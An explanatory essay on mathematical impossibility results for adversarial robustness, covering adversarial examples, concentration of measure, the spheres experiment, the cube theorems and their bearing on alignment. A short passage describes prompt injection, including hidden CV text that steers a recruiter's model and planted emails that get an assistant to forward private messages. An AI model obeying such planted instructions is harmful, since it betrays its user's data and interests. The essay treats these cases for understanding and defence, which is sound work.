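# Are some AI model failures mathematically unavoidable, and what follows for alignment?

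## What a proof of unavoidable failure says

Most kinds of machine-learning mistake become rarer with more data, larger models or better training. But since 2018 researchers have also proved that, under certain assumptions, every system of a given kind must fail on some inputs, whatever its designers do. These theorems are impossibility results, which show that no system of a given kind can have a particular set of properties under the stated assumptions. The early results concerned programs that label images. Later ones concern language models and guardrails, which are the rules, filters or classifiers that developers place around a model to block unwanted inputs or outputs. *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* (2026) describes a growing body of such work on alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend.

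These theorems now appear in official guidance. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) is a taxonomy of attacks published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. It lists, among the field's basic difficulties, results implying that fully robust systems "may be mathematically impossible without additional assumptions". If the assumptions behind a proof describe real systems, some safety work is pursuing an unreachable goal, but it would be premature to give up on that goal if they don't.

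### Classifiers and adversarial examples

A classifier is a program that gives each input one label from a fixed list. An image classifier receives a greyscale picture of 28 by 28 pixels as a list of 784 numbers, each between 0 (black) and 1 (white). The picture is therefore a point in a 784-dimensional cube with sides of length 1. The classifier divides that cube into regions, one per label, and every point in the region for "3" gets the label "3". *Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) defines a classifier this way, as a function that divides the space into separate sets. The definition isn't specific to neural networks, so a single theorem can cover every classifier.

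An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a model get it wrong. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the name in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They took pictures that a network labelled correctly and used an optimisation procedure to search for the smallest change to each picture that would make the network label it differently. They found such a change for every picture and every network they tried, and the altered pictures were hard to tell from the originals by eye. AlexNet, a network that recognises objects in photographs, labelled a whole set of altered pictures "ostrich".

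In their experiments with handwritten digits, one small network misread about 2% of digits it had not seen in training. The error rate was 2.2% when the researchers added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.06 on the 0-to-1 scale, but 100% when they added changes of about the same size chosen for that network. Random changes of this size therefore almost never caused an error, even though a directed search always found one that did. The chosen changes also worked on a second network trained on entirely different digits. Magnified to a size of 0.1, they made it misread 43% of digits, compared with 2.7% for random noise of that size.

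Szegedy and colleagues suggested, as a tentative explanation, that the bad inputs are extremely improbable but that some lie close to virtually every test picture. Later proofs gave this guess mathematical support using concentration of measure, the fact that in many high-dimensional spaces almost every point lies close to any set that is not tiny.

The 2013 discovery concerned deep networks, but the underlying problem is older. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) traces it to 2004, when researchers showed that a few well-chosen changes could get a spam email past a linear filter while keeping the message readable. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) also argues that the weakness is not specific to deep networks, since linear classifiers share it. The consequences can be physical. Vassilev and colleagues cite cases in which altered images led classifiers to mistake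 stop signs for speed limit signs and autonomous vehicles to swerve into oncoming lanes.

### Budgets, distances and two kinds of accuracy

"Altered slightly" needs a measure. The perturbation budget, written ε (epsilon), is the largest change to an input that the attacker may make, and its meaning depends on how one measures distance. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, describe the three usual choices for images:

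- L∞, the largest change to any single pixel
- L2, the ordinary Euclidean distance between the two pictures as points in space
- L0, the number of pixels changed

Suppose an attacker brightens every pixel of a 784-pixel picture by 0.1. The L∞ distance is 0.1, the L2 distance is 2.8 and the L0 distance is 784. Turning one black pixel white instead gives a distance of 1 on all three measures. An L∞ limit of 0.1 allows only the first change, and an L0 limit of 1 allows only the second. A theorem about one distance may therefore have little bearing on another.

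Shafahi and colleagues say that a picture from class c has an ε-adversarial example if some point within distance ε of it gets a label other than c. This definition assumes that no point within that distance really belongs to another class. If ε is large enough to allow a 3 to be redrawn as an 8, a classifier that answers "8" counts as fooled even though it is right. Carlini and Wagner concede that no distance measure matches human perception perfectly, and Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, call the choice of permitted changes "domain specific". For instance, rotating a picture slightly moves it far in L2 distance but hardly changes what a person sees.

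A classifier can be scored in two ways. Standard accuracy is the share of ordinary test inputs it gets right. Robust accuracy is the share it gets right under every change within the budget. Tsipras and colleagues express the difference in terms of loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. Ordinary training is meant to lower the average loss, while robust training is meant to lower the average, across inputs, of the worst loss that any permitted change can cause. Making no change is always within the budget, so robust accuracy can never exceed standard accuracy, but it can be far lower. The digit network above had a standard accuracy of about 98%, and its robust accuracy is zero for any budget that allows the changes Szegedy's group found.

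Robust accuracy is also much harder to measure, because "every change" covers far more cases than anyone can try. When one attack fails, another may still succeed. Defensive distillation, a defence that trains a second network on the softened outputs of a first, had cut the success rate of known attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner then built three new attacks that succeeded on every image. Attacks can therefore give only an upper limit on robust accuracy, and a guaranteed lower limit requires a proof. Most safety claims are worst-case claims of this kind. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) contrasts mainstream AI research, which shows what a system can do, with safety research, which has to give evidence about what nobody can make it do.

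### How language models fail

A language model writes text instead of choosing a label, and it fails when the meaning of that text is wrong or harmful, as with a false claim or dangerous help. Such output from a generative model is called semantic misbehaviour. A hallucination is a plausible but false statement that a language model presents as true. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to do what its developers trained it to refuse. In a prompt injection, someone plants instructions in material a model reads, and the model follows them against its user's interest. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides text in a CV telling the recruiter's model to approve it for interview.

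Many of these cases have no original input that someone changed slightly, and so no obvious budget limiting the size of the change. Theorems about small changes to images therefore don't automatically apply to them.

### Four questions to ask of a theorem

Impossibility results vary a great deal in what they establish, and their titles often promise more than the theorems deliver. Four questions bring out the differences:

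1. Does the result cover every system, or only one that its authors constructed?
2. What does it assume about the data, the attacker and the system?
3. Does it prove that a failure exists, that failures are frequent, or that an attacker can find one?
4. What would escape it?

"Every" can mean every system, every task, or both. The theorem of Shafahi and colleagues applies to any classifier on a broad class of problems. Tsipras and colleagues also prove a result for any classifier, but only on one artificial task that they designed for the purpose. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) covers most networks of one type. *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2025) extends its conclusions to any present or future AI system containing information that users must not extract. Breadth tends to limit what a proof can show, since a proof that covers every system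 cannot rely on facts about any particular one.

What such a proof shows usually depends on its assumptions. Shafahi and colleagues assume that each class of pictures spreads out over the cube to some degree; if the pictures crowd into a small enough part of it, their bound guarantees nothing. Carlini and Wagner assume that the attacker has complete access to the network. Biggio and Roli sort attackers by how much they know and add that the task may also restrict them, since someone disguising a malicious program, for example, has to keep it working. Assumptions about the system can look harmless, such as the requirement that similar inputs produce similar outputs.

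Computers now check some of these proofs line by line, including the proof of the guardrail theorem in *The Defense Trilemma* (Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues, 2026). Such a check shows whether the theorem's conclusion follows from its assumptions, but people still have to examine any guardrail in use to find out whether the assumptions describe it.

Readers most often make mistakes about whether a failure exists, how often it occurs and whether anyone can find it. SHA-256, for example, is a hash function, which turns any file into a short fingerprint that software uses to detect tampering. According to eHash's *SHA-256/224*, the fingerprint has 256 bits and the input may have almost 2^64 bits. There are vastly more possible inputs than fingerprints, so at least two inputs must share one. This is a complete proof of unavoidable failure, and it applies to every function that reduces long inputs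 to short outputs. The failure has been harmless so far because nobody has found such a pair. SHA-256 scrambles its input in 64 steps. In *Pushing Collision Attacks on SHA-2 to 39 Steps*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) reach only 38 of them for SHA-256, and their attack needs about 2^104 operations, far too many to carry out.

That comfort may not last. In July 2026, *Claude found mathematical flaws in two cryptographic algorithms that years of expert review missed* (Constantin, 2026) reported that an AI model took 60 hours to halve the key strength of HAWK, a digital signature scheme. No system in use was affected, but by December The Wall Street Journal's *AI Cryptography Breakthroughs Spark Fears of a Bitcoin Doomsday* (2026) reported that prominent figures in cybersecurity were worried about the encryption behind digital currencies. The counting argument has not changed, but whether it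 matters depends on who is searching and with what tools.

A language model that reads a person's incoming email, and can also send messages and open files, will obey the text of some possible email. This failure is serious because any stranger can send such an email, and David C points out that an attacker has endless ways to rephrase one that a filter blocks. Vassilev and colleagues describe how a successful attack could make the model forward private messages to the attacker or send the same planted instructions to everyone in the contact list. Emails that the model will obey may be a tiny fraction of all possible emails, just as colliding pairs are a tiny fraction of all pairs of files. The email case is worse because bad inputs are easy to find and an attacker can use the model's access to messages and files.

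The model case for escaping an impossibility result is Arrow's theorem in voting theory, which shows that no rule for combining individual rankings of three or more options into a group ranking can meet a short list of reasonable conditions together. People still vote, and designers of voting rules now ask which condition to relax. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) proposes reading impossibility results in AI the same way, as specifications of what a design must give up, and concedes that a result whose only lesson was to avoid the problem entirely would count against the proposal. For AI systems, the usual ways out are to let the system refuse some inputs, to accept some rate of error, or to build something outside the class that the theorem covers. A way out can also make the model useless, as when a guardrail escapes the theorem of Bhatt and colleagues by replacing every prompt with the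 same harmless one.

### Elimination and containment

Elimination, as a safety goal, means that a kind of failure never occurs. Software engineers have sometimes achieved this, as with SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Parameterised queries prevent this by sending the typed text to the database separately from the command, so the database can never treat it as an instruction. David C doubts that prompt injection will ever have a comparable fix, because a language model does not inherently distinguish instructions from data and only predicts the next piece of text.

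Containment aims to make failures rare, hard to cause, limited in effect and recoverable. For the email assistant, David C recommends dropping the model's privileges to those of the sender while it processes that sender's material. A planted instruction may still fool the model, but a model reading a stranger's email can then do no more than the stranger could. Where the remaining risk is too great, he suggests, a language model may be the wrong tool.

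A proof that some bad input exists rules out elimination for the systems it covers, but it doesn't rule out containment, which allows for some bad inputs. To count against containment as well, a theorem would have to show that failures are common, easy to find or impossible to limit, which is much harder to prove.

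## Two concentric spheres: rare errors close to almost every input

Szegedy's group guessed that errors can be very rare and still lie close to almost every input. This is hard to check on photographs, because nobody can write down exactly which pictures belong to which class. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) therefore built an artificial task in which the right answer is known for every input. They described it in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, first circulated as *Adversarial Spheres*.

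### The task and the network

The task uses two spheres around the same centre in a space of 500 dimensions, an inner one of radius 1 and an outer one of radius 1.3. A sphere here means only the surface. Each input is a list of 500 numbers giving a random point on one of the spheres, and the classifier has to identify which one. A simple rule solves the task by adding up the squares of the 500 numbers, which gives 1 for the inner sphere and 1.69 for the outer.

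Gilmer and colleagues trained an ordinary neural network, with two hidden layers of 1,000 units each, on 50 million points. They then tested it on 10 million new points from each sphere, and it classified all 20 million correctly. They put its error rate at less than 1 in 10 million, though the test doesn't establish that the rate is zero.

Next they searched for errors deliberately. From a random starting point on the inner sphere, the search took small steps that raised the network's loss, and it moved the point back onto the sphere after each step. The correct answer therefore stayed the same, and a wrong answer was a real mistake. The search found mistakes at a mean distance of 0.18 from the starting point, while the closest two of 10,000 random points on the same sphere were 1.25 apart. Errors too rare to turn up in 20 million random trials were thus, on average, about seven times closer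 to the starting point than the closest two sampled points were to each other. The true distance may be smaller, since the search can miss the nearest error.

The effect depended on dimension. At 100 dimensions the mean distance was about 0.7, and as the dimension fell further, the search eventually found no errors, though some may have existed.

### Why a small region can be near everything

On a sphere of radius 1, the squares of a point's coordinates add up to 1. With n coordinates the average square is 1/n, so a typical coordinate is about 1/√n in size, or 0.045 in 500 dimensions. Whichever direction we call north, a point's height above the equator is just one coordinate, so nearly every point lies close to the equator. This is called concentration of measure on the sphere.

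Suppose a classifier's errors fill a cap around the north pole that covers 1% of a sphere's surface. On a globe, this cap extends down to a latitude of about 79 degrees, which is far from most places. In 500 dimensions, it has to extend down to about 6 degrees to cover 1% of the surface, which puts it close to almost every point.

Errors need not form a cap, but a limit worked out for the cap holds for every classifier. This follows from the isoperimetric inequality for regions on a sphere. If you enlarge a region by adding every point within a fixed distance of it, a cap gains the least of all regions of the same size. A cap therefore keeps errors farthest from the average point, and any other arrangement of the same size puts them at least as close.

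That gives the theorem of Gilmer and colleagues. Let p be a model's accuracy on the inner sphere, at least 0.5 and less than 1, and let d be the mean distance from a random point on that sphere to the nearest error. Then

d ≤ O(Φ⁻¹(p) / √n)

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations above the mean at which a bell curve has a share p of its area to the left. The O allows for a constant factor, which they set to 1 when they plot the limit. In 500 dimensions an error rate of 1 in 100 then gives a distance of about 0.10, and 1 in 10 million gives 0.23. Doubling the first distance would mean cutting errors from 1 in 100 to roughly 1 in 600,000.

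Real networks came close to this limit. Gilmer and colleagues trained 60 of them, using three designs and five amounts of data. During training, whenever errors were frequent enough to count, they measured the error rate and the distance from typical points to the nearest error. In each case the errors were nearly as far away as the error rate allowed. A network with 29 million parameters kept its errors about as far away as a much simpler one with the same error rate. On this task, then, rearranging the errors would gain almost nothing, so a defence has to make them far rarer. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), which restates the bound in a general theory of deep learning, says the bound probably doesn't explain adversarial examples in practice by itself.

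### Classes that share one sphere

Shafahi and colleagues proved a related theorem for a different arrangement, in which all the classes lie on a single sphere of radius 1. They measure distance along the surface, in radians. Pick a class c to which the classifier assigns at most half of the sphere; with two or more classes there is always one. Let V be the density of class c where it is most crowded, compared with an even spread over the whole sphere. A class spread evenly over everything has V = 1, and a class spread evenly over a tenth of the surface has V = 10. The proof then takes five steps:

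1. The points to which the classifier gives some label other than c cover at least half of the sphere.
2. Enlarge that region by adding every point within ε of it. By the isoperimetric inequality, the result is at least as large as a half-sphere enlarged by ε.
3. A half-sphere enlarged by ε covers at least 1 − √(π/8) · exp(−(n − 1)ε²/2) of the surface.
4. Call a point safe if the classifier labels it c and gives no other label within ε of it. The safe points are exactly those outside the enlarged region, so they cover at most √(π/8) · exp(−(n − 1)ε²/2) of the surface.
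5. A random member of class c falls among the safe points at most V times as often as an evenly spread point would. Its chance of being safe is therefore at most V · √(π/8) · exp(−(n − 1)ε²/2).

Every member of the class that isn't safe is either misclassified already or has an ε-adversarial example.

The third step depends on dimension. On an ordinary sphere, the points within 0.1 radians of a given half, including the half itself, cover about 55% of the surface. In 1,001 dimensions, the exponent is −1,000 × 0.01 / 2 = −5, and by the formula these points cover at least about 99.6% of the surface. If a class is spread evenly over the sphere, at most about 0.4% of its members are then safe from a change of 0.1 radians.

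The guarantee weakens as the density V increases. It falls from 99.6% to about 96% at V = 10 and disappears once V reaches 237, so a class packed into less than 1/237 of the surface may be safe from changes of this size. *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (2023) illustrates this possibility with calculations for a sphere in 100 dimensions, where a classifier becomes quite robust once both classes are concentrated in small regions.

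The five steps don't require the classifier to make a mistake, so the theorem also covers perfect classifiers. Suppose class A is the northern half of the sphere, class B is the southern half, and a classifier labels every point correctly. In 1,001 dimensions, almost every point in A lies within 0.1 radians of the equator, so a small step takes it into B, where the classifier correctly answers "B". The theorem still counts this as an adversarial example, but for a perfect classifier it shows only that the task itself leaves almost no room between the classes.

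The theorem also doesn't rule out a robust solution to Gilmer and colleagues' task. It applies only when the classifier assigns class c to at most half of the sphere. In their task each class has its own sphere, so a perfect classifier gives the whole inner sphere one label.

### Any concentrated space

In *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018) extended the argument about errors from spheres to any space of inputs with a distance and a probability distribution. They use the concentration function α(b), which is the largest share of inputs that can lie farther than b from a region containing at least half of the probability. In a concentrated space, α(b) falls quickly as b grows. They define adversarial risk as the share of inputs that have a misclassified input within the budget.

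They prove that if a classifier's error rate is greater than α(b₁), more than half of all inputs lie within b₁ of an error. If the attacker can move an input a further b₂, all but a share α(b₂) of inputs lie within b₁ + b₂ of an error.

The first part follows by contradiction. Suppose that at least half of the inputs were farther than b₁ from every error. By the definition of α, all but a share α(b₁) of the space would lie within b₁ of these inputs. The errors take up more than α(b₁), so at least one error would lie within b₁ of one of these inputs, which contradicts the assumption. For the second part, the inputs within b₁ of an error make up more than half of the space, so by the same definition all but a share α(b₂) of inputs lie within b₂ of them.

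On the sphere in 1,001 dimensions, α(0.1) is at most about 0.42%. A classifier that errs on 0.5% of inputs therefore has an error within 0.1 radians of more than half of them, and within 0.2 radians of at least 99.6%.

Many familiar spaces are concentrated in this way, including bell-curve distributions in many dimensions and lists of independent random values. If a classifier is wrong on 1% of inputs, each made of 10,000 independent random bits, a formula that Mahloujifar and colleagues use for such lists implies that flipping at most 304 bits is enough to reach an error from at least 99% of inputs. They also apply the argument to training data, treating the whole training set as one long list. Suppose a deterministic learning method, given a million random examples, has a 1% chance of producing an unacceptably inaccurate model. An attacker who sees the full set can raise that chance to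 at least 99% by replacing about 3,000 examples with other correctly labelled ones. Both results show that such changes exist, but they don't establish how much computation an attacker would need to find them.

This more general proof gives worse constants than an exact isoperimetric inequality does, and it has to assume an error rate above α(b₁). Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, point out that this kind of theorem, unlike that of Shafahi and colleagues, applies only to imperfect classifiers. They also doubt that real image classes are spread out enough for either theorem to apply.

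### Is perfection realistic on this task?

The theorems of Gilmer and of Mahloujifar do not constrain a classifier with no errors, since there is no error region to enlarge. Such a classifier exists for the two spheres. It measures a point's distance from the centre and labels the point "inner" if that distance is below 1.15. *Constructing a provably adversarially-robust classifier from a high accuracy one* (2019) notes that the best classifier for this task has no adversarial risk at a budget of 0.15, half the gap between the spheres.

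Training can find a solution of this kind, though not reliably. Gilmer and colleagues tried a network whose hidden units square their inputs, which suits the task. After a suitable rotation of the input, this network multiplies each of the 500 squared coordinates by a learned weight, adds up the results and answers "inner" if the total is below 1. It classifies every point correctly exactly when every weight is between 0.59 and 1. When the network was trained on 50 million points, all 500 weights fell in that range.

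Trained on 1 million points, the network again made no errors on 20 million test points, yet most of its weights were outside the range. A random point spreads its length over all 500 directions, so the effects of weights that are too high and too low cancel out. They don't cancel for a point that lies mainly along one direction with a bad weight, so the network misclassifies it. Gilmer and colleagues estimated the error rate at far below one in a billion, so no feasible random test would have distinguished this network from the perfect one.

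Ordinary training can even introduce errors into a network that starts with none. When the same network was given error-free weights and trained further, its average loss kept falling while its worst-case loss rose, and after 1,000 steps it made errors again. This can happen because the training procedure minimizes average loss and does nothing specific to prevent errors on the last fraction of a percent of inputs.

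Part of the difficulty comes from the network's design. Bachmann, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Hofmann (2021), in *Uniform Convergence, Adversarial Spheres and a Simple Remedy*, studied spheres of radius 1 and 1.11 in 100 dimensions. They moved each training point straight across to the other sphere, where the opposite label is correct. With little data, the idealised, infinitely wide networks they analysed got all of these points wrong. Such networks rely heavily on a point's direction, but on this task only its distance from the centre determines the label. Either more data or a larger constant term in the output layer eliminated these errors. The test covers only this kind of move, so it doesn't show that the corrected networks resist every small change.

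In *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features*, Garg, Sharan and colleagues (2018) used the geometry directly instead of a neural network. In high dimensions, two random points on the inner sphere are almost always about 1.41 apart, two on the outer sphere about 1.84, and one from each about 1.64. Linking every pair closer than about 1.49 therefore connects the inner points to each other and leaves the outer points isolated, and moving a point slightly doesn't change its links. They proved that a classifier built on these links needs a modest amount of data and fails on a share of inputs that shrinks exponentially with dimension. The guarantee covers changes of up to 0.0375, a quarter of what the ideal rule withstands.

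So a designer who knows that only distance from the centre matters can realistically build a perfect or nearly perfect network for this task. If the network is imperfect, an attacker still has to find its errors. Gilmer and colleagues used the network's internals to search for them, and an attacker who can only submit inputs and read the answers has a harder job. In *Query Complexity of Adversarial Attacks*, Głuch and Urbanke (2020) proved that, against the squaring network on this task, such an attacker needs a number of queries at least proportional to the dimension to do half as well as one who knows the network completely. The true number may be higher, but a minimum that grows only in proportion to the dimension is weak protection against an attacker who can automate the queries.

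## Photographs: whether real images meet the proofs' assumptions

Digital pictures are points in a cube, so theorems about spheres don't cover them directly. Shafahi and colleagues therefore proved a second theorem, for the cube. Whether it applies to photographs depends on how tightly each class of pictures is packed. Researchers have since tried to determine this in several ways.

### A theorem for the cube

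Like the sphere theorem, this one concerns any class c to which a classifier assigns at most half of the space. Its decisive quantity is the peak density U, the counterpart of V on the sphere: the density of the class at its most crowded point, divided by the density of uniform noise, in which every pixel takes a random value independently of the others. Take a random picture from class c. The chance that the classifier gets it wrong, or that some change of Euclidean length ε or less moves it to another label, is at least

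1 − U · exp(−πε²) / (2πε)

The proof follows the same steps as on the sphere, except that nobody knows which shapes grow least in a cube. Shafahi's group avoids this problem by using a bell-curve distribution, where the answer is known. Replacing each coordinate of a random bell-curve point with its percentile gives a random point in the cube. This shrinks every distance by a factor of at least √(2π), about 2.5, so enlarging a region of the cube by a given distance makes it grow at least as much as the matching bell-curve region grows when enlarged by about 2.5 times that distance.

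The formula doesn't include the number of pixels, n, but the cube's diagonal has length √n. For a 784-pixel picture, the diagonal is 28, so a change of length 1 is fairly small. If a class is as spread out as noise, the formula guarantees that a change of this size is enough to cause misclassification for 99.3% of its pictures.

That guarantee disappears once U reaches about 145. (The printed theorem has 2π in the exponent where its proof gives π, which would put the limit near 3,400. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues correct the error.) If the pictures in a class never use the brighter half of the range in eight particular pixels, the class fits into 1/256 of the cube. Its peak density is then at least 256, and the theorem guarantees nothing. Images of handwritten digits leave far more than eight pixels near the edges black.

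Allowing larger alterations doesn't bring photographs within the theorem's density limit. Shafahi and colleagues illustrate their paper with photographs altered by a distance of 10, where the formula's density limit is about 10^138. A class of images exceeds that limit if 460 of its pixel values stay within half their range, and a colour photograph often has tens or hundreds of thousands of values.

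The result also depends on how the change to a picture is measured. If an attacker can change a few pixels by any amount, a separate version of the theorem shows that changing 65 pixels is enough to get 99% of pictures misclassified in an evenly spread class of 784-pixel pictures. If the limit is instead on the largest change to any one pixel, the guarantee is much weaker, because the formula stays the same but realistic limits are far below 1. A better proof wouldn't help much, because some regions of the cube do grow as slowly as the formula implies.

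Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues extended the theorem in 2026 to attackers who want a particular wrong label. If that label covers at least a thousandth of the cube, adding about 1.5 to the budget is enough for any number of pixels. But this guarantee also no longer holds when the class is densely packed.

### Why the number of pixels isn't to blame

Networks that classify photographs are easier to fool than networks that classify digits, and photographs have more pixels. To test whether the pixels are the cause, Shafahi and colleagues enlarged the pictures in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They replaced each pixel with a block of b by b identical pixels, which adds dimensions but no information. They proved that changes of length ε defeat every classifier on a given share of the original digits if and only if changes of length bε defeat every classifier on the same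 share of the enlarged ones. Enlarging a picture also multiplies its length as a vector by b, so the changes stay the same size relative to the picture.

The proof works by resizing pictures. We can turn a robust classifier for large pictures into one for small pictures by enlarging the small ones before feeding them in. We can also go the other way by averaging each block of a large picture to shrink it, which shortens any change by a factor of at least b.

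In experiments, ordinary networks became much easier to fool when pictures of digits were enlarged. Since the underlying limit had not changed, the training was the cause. Adversarial training, in which a network learns from attacked pictures, removed the effect. Each time the sides of the pictures doubled, the networks withstood changes about twice as large, as the theorem predicts.

They also compared digits enlarged to 56 by 56 pixels with CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. The two have almost the same number of dimensions, 3,136 and 3,072, but the photographs were far easier to attack, with or without adversarial training. They suggest that photographs vary more, so their classes spread out more and have a lower peak density. This is plausible, but they did not measure the density of either collection. They conclude that whether adversarial examples are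 inevitable is an "ill-posed" question. Every task has some limit on robustness, but that limit depends on the data, the attacker's strength and the measure of distance, and nobody knows the exact distribution of real images.

### If a smooth generator made the images

Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, start instead from an assumption about where images come from. They suppose that a generative model makes each picture from a list of d random numbers, called a latent vector, with each number drawn from a bell curve. They also suppose that the model is smooth, so that a small change to the latent vector makes only a small change to the picture. In the simplest case, moving the latent vector by a distance t moves the picture by at most L · t. If the classifier gives no label to more than half of the pictures, the share of pictures that lie within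 η of another label is at least

1 − √(π/2) · exp(−(η/L)²/2)

Each label corresponds to a region of the latent space, and by concentration of measure almost every latent vector lies close to a region with a different label. A small change to the vector is therefore enough to change the label, and because the map from latent vectors to images is smooth, the picture changes only slightly.

At η = 2L the formula gives 83%. To judge whether 2L is small, Fawzi and colleagues scale the pictures so that their typical length is about √d. With L = 1, the change is about a fifth of a typical picture's length for 100 latent numbers and a fiftieth for 10,000. Its relative size therefore depends on the number of latent numbers, not the number of pixels. The generator could also have produced the altered picture itself, so a defender can't reject it as unnatural. Another theorem shows that two accurate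 classifiers share most of these weaknesses, which fits the 2013 finding that adversarial examples carry over from one network to another.

To apply their bound to CIFAR-10, they trained a generator with 100 latent variables and estimated how smooth it was. The bound then implies that, for a quarter of the pictures, a change of at most 10% of the average picture's length is enough to alter the label. For the most robust network they tested, 0.2% was enough to do this. The network was thus about 50 times more fragile than the theorem requires, so the theorem can't explain most of its weakness. On photographs of house numbers, the bound was 36% and the corresponding figure for the best network was 1.4%.

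The smoothness assumption is open to question. A smooth generator that makes both cats and dogs also makes everything in between, and the theorem counts the label of every such picture. A reviewer for NeurIPS, the conference where the work was published, doubted that this was the right task to study. Fawzi and colleagues point out that if only large changes fool human vision, their result implies that natural images cannot come from a smooth generator with very many latent numbers. A separate generator for each class would be one way to avoid this problem, since no smooth path would then have to connect the classes.

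### Estimating the limit from real datasets

A third approach is to estimate concentration from the pictures themselves. In *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019) fix a budget and a minimum error rate, then look for the set of pictures that makes up at least that share of the data and grows least when enlarged by the budget. If a classifier made all its mistakes in that set, the enlarged set would contain every picture that an attacker could turn into a mistake. The share of the data outside the enlarged set is the intrinsic robustness, the highest robust accuracy that concentration allows for classifiers with at least that error rate.

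Nobody can search every possible set, so they searched only sets built from simple shapes. When the limit was on the largest change to any pixel, they covered the densest clusters of training pictures with boxes and treated everything outside the boxes as errors. The errors are therefore unusual pictures, far from most others. They then used separate test pictures to measure how much the error set grew. The table compares the results with those of the best robust networks of the time.

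| Dataset and largest pixel change | Error set found | After enlargement | Network's ordinary error | Network's error under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 1.35% | 8.28% | 1.20% | 10.70% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 14.22% | 29.21% | 12.70% | 52.96% |

On MNIST, the network's error under attack came close to the estimated limit. On CIFAR-10, concentration accounts for an error of about 29%, nearly 24 percentage points less than the network's. Even 29% is probably too high an estimate of the unavoidable error, since the search didn't cover every shape of set, and one it missed might grow less. The MNIST result also depends on how distance is measured. With a Euclidean budget of 1.5, the best set found grew only from 1.08% to 2.12%, while the best network failed on 20% of pictures under attack.

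These figures show that a slowly growing error set exists, but not that anyone can train a classifier whose mistakes fall there. Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty*, object that the method ignores labels. In their example of two overlapping bell-shaped classes, the error set that grows least lies at the far edge of one class, where any sensible classifier would be right, but real classifiers make their mistakes near the border between the two.

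They therefore restricted the search to error sets containing enough ambiguous pictures. Another team had collected labels from many people for CIFAR-10's 10,000 test pictures. Zhang and Evans used these to score each picture from 0, when everyone agrees with the official label, to 2, when everyone agrees on a different one. The average score was below 0.1 for all test pictures, but between 0.17 and 0.23 for those that leading robust networks got wrong. Requiring error sets to have an average score of at least 0.17 lowered the attainable robust accuracy from about 90% to about 82% for classifiers with at least 8% ordinary error and the same budget of 8/255. The best network at the time reached 66% robust accuracy.

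The estimated ceiling of 82% would not apply to a classifier that made fewer mistakes, or made them on clearer pictures. One network's robust accuracy rose only from 59.5% to 60.4% when it refused to label the 2% of pictures with the highest ambiguity scores.

Ambiguity also limits accuracy, independently of high-dimensional geometry. If people disagree about what a picture shows, no classifier can match every label. The lowest error any classifier can achieve is called the Bayes error. *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* (2024) applies this idea to certified robust accuracy, which counts only inputs for which a proof guarantees the right answer under every permitted change. It notes that more than a third of the relabelled CIFAR-10 pictures have no single agreed label. Most of the disagreement is slight, though, since more than 80% of the test pictures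 scored below 0.1 on Zhang and Evans's scale.

### What a robust classifier requires of the data

Ambar Pal, Jeremias Sulam and René Vidal reverse the question in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* and ask what data must look like for a robust classifier to exist. They scale all inputs to fit inside a ball of radius 1 in n dimensions. Suppose that a classifier is right about all but a share δ of inputs under every change of length up to ε. They prove that at least one class then has all but a share δ of its members inside a set of volume at most

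C · exp(−nε)

where C is the volume of the region to which the classifier gives that label. When the classes are equally common, every class must be packed in this way, though a larger share of its members may lie outside the set.

This is because a robustly classified picture has to lie more than ε inside its region, and in many dimensions nearly all of a region's volume is close to its surface. With 784 dimensions and ε = 0.1, removing that outer layer leaves at most about 10^−34 of the region. Data can still meet the condition without looking tightly packed, since in 784 dimensions a ball nine-tenths as wide as another has only about 10^−36 of its volume.

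Even if each class occupies a tiny volume, a robust classifier may not exist, because two classes might occupy the same volume. Pal and colleagues prove that one does exist if each class lies mostly in its own set and few of its members come within 2ε of another class's set. The classifier gives each class's label to everything within ε of that class's set, so small changes rarely move a picture to the wrong label. The proof doesn't provide a general method for finding the sets or training the classifier.

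Their paper calls this packing "concentration", which is easy to confuse with concentration of measure. *Certified Robustness against Sparse Adversarial Perturbations via Data Localization* (2024) renames it localization and shows how the two differ. Uniform noise squeezed into a smaller cube in one corner occupies a tiny volume, so it is highly localized. But if distance means the number of pixels changed, the noise is exactly as concentrated as before. Localization that helps against small Euclidean changes may therefore give no protection against large changes to a few pixels.

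The newest measurements suggest that real image classes take up very little volume. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues used photographs of vegetable seeds, photographs of food, and AI-generated pictures sorted by the generator that made them. They drew a box around each class, aligned with the main directions in which its pictures vary. The boxes for the seed classes had an average volume of about exp(−0.80n) at 32 by 32 pixels and about exp(−2.91n) at 96 by 96, where n is the number of colour values in an image.

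With the first figure, the cube theorem's guarantee would apply only to an attacker who could change a typical pixel value by about half of its full range. At the higher resolution, the attacker would need nearly the whole range. Typical successful attacks in the same study changed pixel values by about 1% or less, far less than the theorem requires.

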